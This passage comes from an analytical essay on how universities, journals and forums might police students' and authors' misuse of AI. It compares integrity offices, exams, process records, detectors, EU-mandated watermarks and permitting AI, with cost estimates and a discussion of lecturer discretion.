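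A submission fee could pay for checking. If an editor's time is worth $60 an hour, $20 would cover a 20-minute first look. But honest authors would have to pay it too, and it would be hardest on those without funding. An author whose university rewards publications might still find the fee worth paying. ICML's policy of rejecting papers by reviewers who broke its rules is better targeted, though it also penalizes their co-authors. Software projects that stop accepting outside code go much further and shut out every newcomer.

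### One thousand suspicions, handled three ways

An example shows how much work three of these designs would save. Suppose a university has 10,000 students who each write five essays a year, and lecturers suspect AI misuse in 1,000 of the 50,000 essays. A formal case takes an average of 56 minutes of a lecturer's time and 106 minutes of other staff time, according to Khaleel and colleagues. Each accused student spends two hours preparing for and attending meetings. All figures except the staff times are invented.

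- **Integrity office.** Lecturers write a 15-minute note on each suspicion. An officer spends 30 minutes on each note and drops 400 cases for lack of evidence. The other 600 take a further 117 minutes of the office's time each, which brings them to the usual 162.
- **Supervised exams.** Exams replace half of the essays, so lecturers have only 500 suspicions, and each becomes a formal case. Each sitting has 50 students and one invigilator, who works for two and a half hours. Setting and marking an exam takes as long as setting and marking an essay.
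- **Process records.** Students spend five minutes per essay saving and sharing a record. Lecturers look at the records only for the 1,000 suspicious essays, for 15 minutes each. The records settle 600 suspicions, and 400 become formal cases.

| Hours per year | Lecturers | Other staff | Students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal case for every suspicion | 930 | 1,770 | 2,000 | 4,700 |
| Integrity office | 250 | 1,670 | 1,200 | 3,120 |
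| Supervised exams for half the essays | 470 | 2,130 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| Process records for every essay | 620 | 710 | 4,970 | 6,300 |

Process records halve the staff's hours but increase total hours by a third, because students spend over 4,000 hours making them, at five minutes for each of 50,000 essays. If saving and sharing a record took less than about three minutes, total hours would fall. The design therefore depends on software making the records automatically.

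The integrity office saves time mainly because it drops 400 cases early. Some of those students will have broken the rule. Lecturers could drop the same cases themselves, and the interviews suggest that they drop many more. If they now report only 200 of the 1,000 and let the rest go after spending 15 minutes on each, the present system takes about 1,140 hours, and an office that received every suspicion would nearly triple that. Lecturers would do less and the university would catch more students, but the office would need a much bigger budget than the first comparison suggests.

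Exams save less time than the office does, because supervising them takes up most of the time they save on cases. However, they also prevent misuse that nobody suspects. If Newton's estimate that about 22 percent of students cheat with AI is right, some 2,200 of these students would have cheated, and 1,000 suspicions would have caught fewer than half of them even if every one were correct.

### Automated first checks

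Many universities already use software to check work before or during marking. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) cites a figure of 98 percent of UK universities using Turnitin. In 2026 several of them decided to stop using it.

Southampton was the first of four large universities to drop Turnitin. In *Turnitin*, a notice to staff, the university explains that new license terms would have let the company use student submissions to train AI services. Turnitin postponed the change, and Carrillo reports that it will not happen before September 1, 2027. But Southampton decided not to renew its contract because the company still intended to revisit the plan. Newcastle followed with similar concerns about data.

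The University of Westminster gave several reasons for ending its Turnitin contract in July 2027, as Luckhurst (2026) reported in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*. It said that having several submission systems confused students and that text matching was "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk," meaning AI-generated work. The university also called AI detectors "probabilistic rather than conclusive" and noted the risk of false positives. In November 2026, University College London (UCL) announced that it would phase out Turnitin's Feedback Studio for submission and marking during the academic year, citing the license terms, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

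Turnitin told Luckhurst that it does not train generative AI on student work, though it does train a classifier that identifies text likely to be AI-written. Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, conceded in Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026) that the company had explained the changes badly. But he also said some universities short of money were using them as an excuse not to renew. Both explanations could be true, since a university facing cuts has more reason to act on a concern about data if doing so also saves the fee.

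Only Westminster's reasons bear directly on policing AI misuse, and they mostly concern proof. Without text matching, though, lecturers will have to search for copied passages themselves, and York's panels relied heavily on text-matching reports. Southampton says it is still looking at alternatives. Most of these contracts run into 2027, so nobody yet knows whether lecturers will spend more time checking or catch fewer students.

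A detector used as a first check can also create more work than it saves. The detector in the earlier example flagged 89 of every 1,000 essays when AI wrote a tenth of them. If the university with 50,000 essays ran them all through it, staff would face this much work:

50 × 89 = 4,450 flags

4,450 flags × 162 minutes = about 12,000 hours

That is more than seven full-time jobs, even though nine flags in ten are correct. Staff would have to ignore most flags or treat them as proof, and treating them as proof would punish hundreds of innocent students. The regulator considers detectors inconsistent and unreliable. The best commercial ones are now more reliable than that on unedited text, but greater accuracy does not shorten the hearings.

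Software saves more work when a person can quickly confirm what it finds, as with ICLR's search for invented references. Reviewers have no similar way to confirm a high score from an AI-text detector.

### Duties on AI companies

AI companies could make AI use easier to prove by marking what their systems write. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model favors one group. A person writing 200 words would pick about 100 from the favored groups by chance. The probability of picking 140 or more by chance is less than one in ten million. Companies' methods are more complicated, but they also rely on evidence that builds up over many words.

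In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies that make or use AI also have to label content that looks authentic but is not. Both duties began on August 2, 2026, but the law does not require students to label their essays.

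Systems already on the EU market before that date had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule, a grace period that has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies. A company's marking method has to be effective and reliable only as far as technically feasible. Systems that assist with standard editing, or do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

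Google has watermarked text in its Gemini app since 2024. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched on or after August 2, but as of October 2026 it had not yet done so for earlier models. OpenAI was marking images and audio at that time but had given no date for text. These details come from *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The deadline for older systems passed days ago, so there is little evidence yet about how well companies are complying.

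Lecturers and moderators can't yet make much use of the watermarks. Ball reports that Anthropic offered its text detector only in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and that its free public checker handled files but not text. A lecturer could also need a separate detector for each company, since each may use its own watermark.

Even with access, a lecturer would learn only that a particular company's AI was probably involved. Anthropic's watermark can't be traced to a person or a conversation, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). This protects privacy. The mark also doesn't show whether the student broke a rule. If a course lets students use AI to polish their English, a chatbot that marks everything it writes would mark the permitted text too. Ball notes that Google's detector can miss edited text, and a student could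 use a model without a watermark.

Watermarks also need enough text to work. Uuk reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice and the main companies settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most forum comments are probably shorter than that.

The design still has a clear advantage over ordinary detectors, because the company that holds the key can calculate how often unmarked text would match by chance, much as ICML could calculate the odds of a reviewer using its planted phrases by accident. The companies pay for the marking, and Anthropic says marked text costs no more to generate than unmarked text. If universities gained access, lecturers could prove more cases of pasted text, though they would still have to talk to the student about it.

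### Permitting AI use

An institution can avoid policing AI use by dropping its rule against it. Lecturers who allow AI in an essay have no reason to ask whether a student used it. arXiv took a similar approach when it allowed AI but banned authors who had plainly not checked its output.

Chirikov argues that a complete ban would not work and would stop students from using AI in helpful ways, such as asking questions they would be embarrassed to ask a lecturer. Chirikov also opposes a single university-wide rule, because responsible use differs between writing, coding and laboratory work.

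Permitting AI can disadvantage students who don't use it. Some told QAA that AI had raised the standard by which staff judged everyone's work. Others object to AI on environmental or ethical grounds, and some universities now require its use without offering an alternative. Chirikov and colleagues found that low-income students used AI less, and Chirikov worries that wealthier students can pay for better tools. An institution that permits AI may therefore need to provide it to students.

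The larger problem with dropping the rule is that an essay's grade may no longer measure what the student can do. Students in QAA's discussions complained that classmates got away with prohibited use, and wanted effective deterrents. Dropping the rule ends uneven enforcement, but it is still unfair to grade an essay that took one student a week against one that took another four minutes. Dropping it works better for practice assignments, or when a supervised exam also counts toward the grade, as at Sydney. A forum where people practice writing fiction can't drop the rule without giving up its purpose.

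Allowing some AI use can take more policing than banning it or allowing it fully. Abrahams and McVitty describe frameworks that sort assignments into two, three or five levels of permitted AI use. Someone has to enforce each boundary between levels, and Saha and colleagues found that detectors could not reliably enforce even a rule that allowed AI only for polishing. A five-level scale may still help honest students understand what is expected.

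### Less work or the same work elsewhere

| Design | Who does the work | Who pays | Who bears the errors | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity officers | Specialists, after a note from the lecturer | University | Accused students | Less if officers sift cases, but more if reporting rises |
| Paid checking hours | Lecturers and assistants | University | Accused students | Unchanged |
| Supervised exams | Lecturers and invigilators | University | Students who do badly under pressure | Slightly less |
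| Vivas for everyone | Lecturers | University | Students who speak badly under pressure | More, unless they replace marking |
| Declarations | Students | Students | Honest students who declare AI use | Slightly less if they prevent misuse |
| Process records | Students, then lecturers | Students, in time and privacy | Students who write outside the software | Mostly moved to students |
| Detectors on every essay | Software, then staff | University | Students with false flags | More, if staff pursue every flag |
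| Watermarks | AI companies, then lecturers | AI companies | Students whose permitted use leaves a mark | Possibly less, once lecturers can check them |
| Dropping the rule | Nobody | Students who avoid AI | Anyone relying on the grade | Much less |

Institutions reduce the work of policing AI misuse most reliably when they have fewer students to suspect. They can do this by supervising assessments or permitting AI, and both change what a grade means. Integrity officers and records of the writing process leave the number of suspicious essays much the same, apart from any students they deter, so they mainly change who handles the cases.

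Moving the work can still be worthwhile. An integrity officer who is trained and paid to do it may treat students better than an assistant working unpaid at night, even if the case takes just as long. Moving work from paid staff to thousands of students whom nobody suspects is much harder to justify.

### The case for discretion

Nearly all of these designs leave a lecturer, moderator or editor to decide whether a doubt is worth pursuing. A university could remove that choice by requiring staff to refer every suspicion, as several already do on paper. In the example, opening a formal case for every suspicion took 4,700 hours, while the lecturers' informal practice took about 1,140. Much of the difference came from lecturers who reconsidered for 15 minutes and dropped the matter.

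Lecturers also know things that a central office would have to find out, such as whether the instructions were confusing or the student's writing had been improving all term. If the evidence is weak, a conversation can satisfy the lecturer that the student understands the work, without an accusation. Staff in QAA's discussions described checking understanding as a better aim than proving wrongdoing. A fixed threshold, such as referring every essay with a detector score above 20 percent, would turn weak suspicions into formal cases.

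Discretion also lets rules fit the subject. A programming lecturer may want students to use AI for routine code, while a lecturer teaching first-year writing may want them to struggle with each sentence.

The case against it is strong too. Inconsistency was the most common concern when QAA's reviews dealt with AI. One staff member described students getting into trouble in one module for something that a lecturer on the same program ignored. Students had to guess what the rules allowed and what their marker would accept. Lecturers with wide discretion can also favor students they like, and some groups attract more suspicion than others.

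These objections are stronger against some uses of discretion than others. A lecturer who talks to a student and drops the matter may let a guilty person off, but an innocent student loses little more than half an hour. Quietly lowering the grade, as some lecturers at Rayyan University did, can do an innocent student much more harm. A lecturer can also set a different AI rule for each assignment without surprising students, provided they know the rule before they start.
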